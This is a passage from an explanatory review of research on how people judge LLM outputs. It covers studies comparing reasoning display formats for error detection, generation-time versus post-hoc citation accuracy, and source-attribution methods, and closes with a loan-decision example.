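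People's confidence was also a poor guide, since it rose more after they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after the right one. There were only two questions of each kind, so the results, including the disclaimer's success on the LSAT, may depend heavily on those questions.

### Six formats for the same reasoning

The layout of the reasoning also affects whether people find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants recruited through class announcements. They chose 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, and inserted one error, a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some solutions. Each participant looked for errors in one solution per format.

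| Format | What the reader sees | Chosen as favorite | Found the inserted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer given without a request for reasoning | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Chain of thought | Plain steps, one after another | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Self-consistency | Steps for the most common of five answers, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
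| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller questions and answers | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its use on the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Readers liked Plan-and-Solve most, but it was among the worst formats for catching errors. Plain steps were the best on both measures. A plan gives readers more text, much of which may contain nothing they can check. People's preferences also didn't match what helped them in the X-ray study, where doctors and students preferred text to heatmaps.

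The evidence that people prefer worse formats is weaker for Least-to-Most. More participants picked it than any other format as the best for locating errors, and participants located 90.5 percent of the errors in it. Its weakness was that readers also reported errors that weren't there. Lim and colleagues also inserted errors into the factual problems only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so readers of those two formats faced a different mix of errors.

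The counts are also small. Plan-and-Solve received 13 votes and the plain chain of thought received 11. Each false-alarm rate comes from fewer than 50 judgments, and 5 and 2 false alarms out of 26 would give the reported 19.2 and 7.7 percent. The larger gap in finding errors is more convincing, but the researchers report no significance tests for these rates. The study measured whether people could find a bad step, which is easier to act on than a vague doubt but isn't the same as rejecting a wrong answer. The solutions averaged about four steps, so the results may not apply to the long traces that R1 generates.

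### Citing sources while writing or afterward

Reliable links made people accept fewer wrong answers in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, but LLMs don't always supply such links. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for LLMs to produce citations, using four datasets. A model can add each citation as it writes, drawing on what it has written and retrieved so far, or it can finish a draft before a second pass adds or checks the citations with the whole text in view.

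The table shows the best or most advanced results for each approach. Correctness combines the share of the system's citations that were correct with the share of all correct citations that the system found. Coverage is the share of expected sources that appeared in the text.

| Dataset | Cited while writing: correctness | Cited while writing: coverage | Cited afterward: correctness | Cited afterward: coverage |
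|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, checking claims | 94% | 27% | 75% | 74% |
| ALCE, open questions | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite, long documents | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS, scientific papers | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |

Adding citations after writing the answer found more of the sources on every dataset, but was less precise when checking claims. For FEVER, the correctness of 94 percent and coverage of 27 percent are hard to reconcile. The system must find at least 89 percent of the right citations to reach that correctness, and coverage is defined as almost the same thing. Perhaps the two figures count different sets of claims.

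Two library experts also checked 100 responses per dataset for each method, adding citations during writing or afterward. The sources supported every claim in 78 percent of responses with citations added afterward and in 69 percent of those with citations added during writing. But 37 percent of the responses with citations added afterward, and 41 percent of the others, contained citations that were made up or outside the reference collection. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterward in high-stakes work. Most of their tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so current systems may invent far fewer citations. Letting the model search for documents mattered more than when it cited them. On FEVER, search raised the correctness of citations added during writing from 27 to 77 percent.

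A second pass can be "post-hoc" in two senses. It can search for any document that supports a sentence, much as a justification written after an answer gives reasons to support it. It can also try to identify which documents the model used, which is closer to what SHAP does for features. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods of this second kind that trace sources through the model's attention patterns and other internal signals. These methods can give fine-grained results for models with no special training, but the extra stage requires more computation.

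*GenerationPrograms* (2025) looks for the sources that contributed to a finished text by having an LLM write a short program that rebuilds the text from them. This method scored 47.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall for each sentence, while the next-best method, prompting an LLM for the citations, scored 7.8. However, a program that rebuilds a sentence from a document shows only one way the sentence could have come about.

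Suppose an LLM declines the applicant with the D3 grade and writes that borrowers with this grade often default. A loan officer who wants to check that statement needs a reliable source for the default rate, whether or not the LLM used it. An auditor who wants to know why the LLM declined the loan must find out which documents affected the decision, and can test a document's effect by removing it and running the LLM again.
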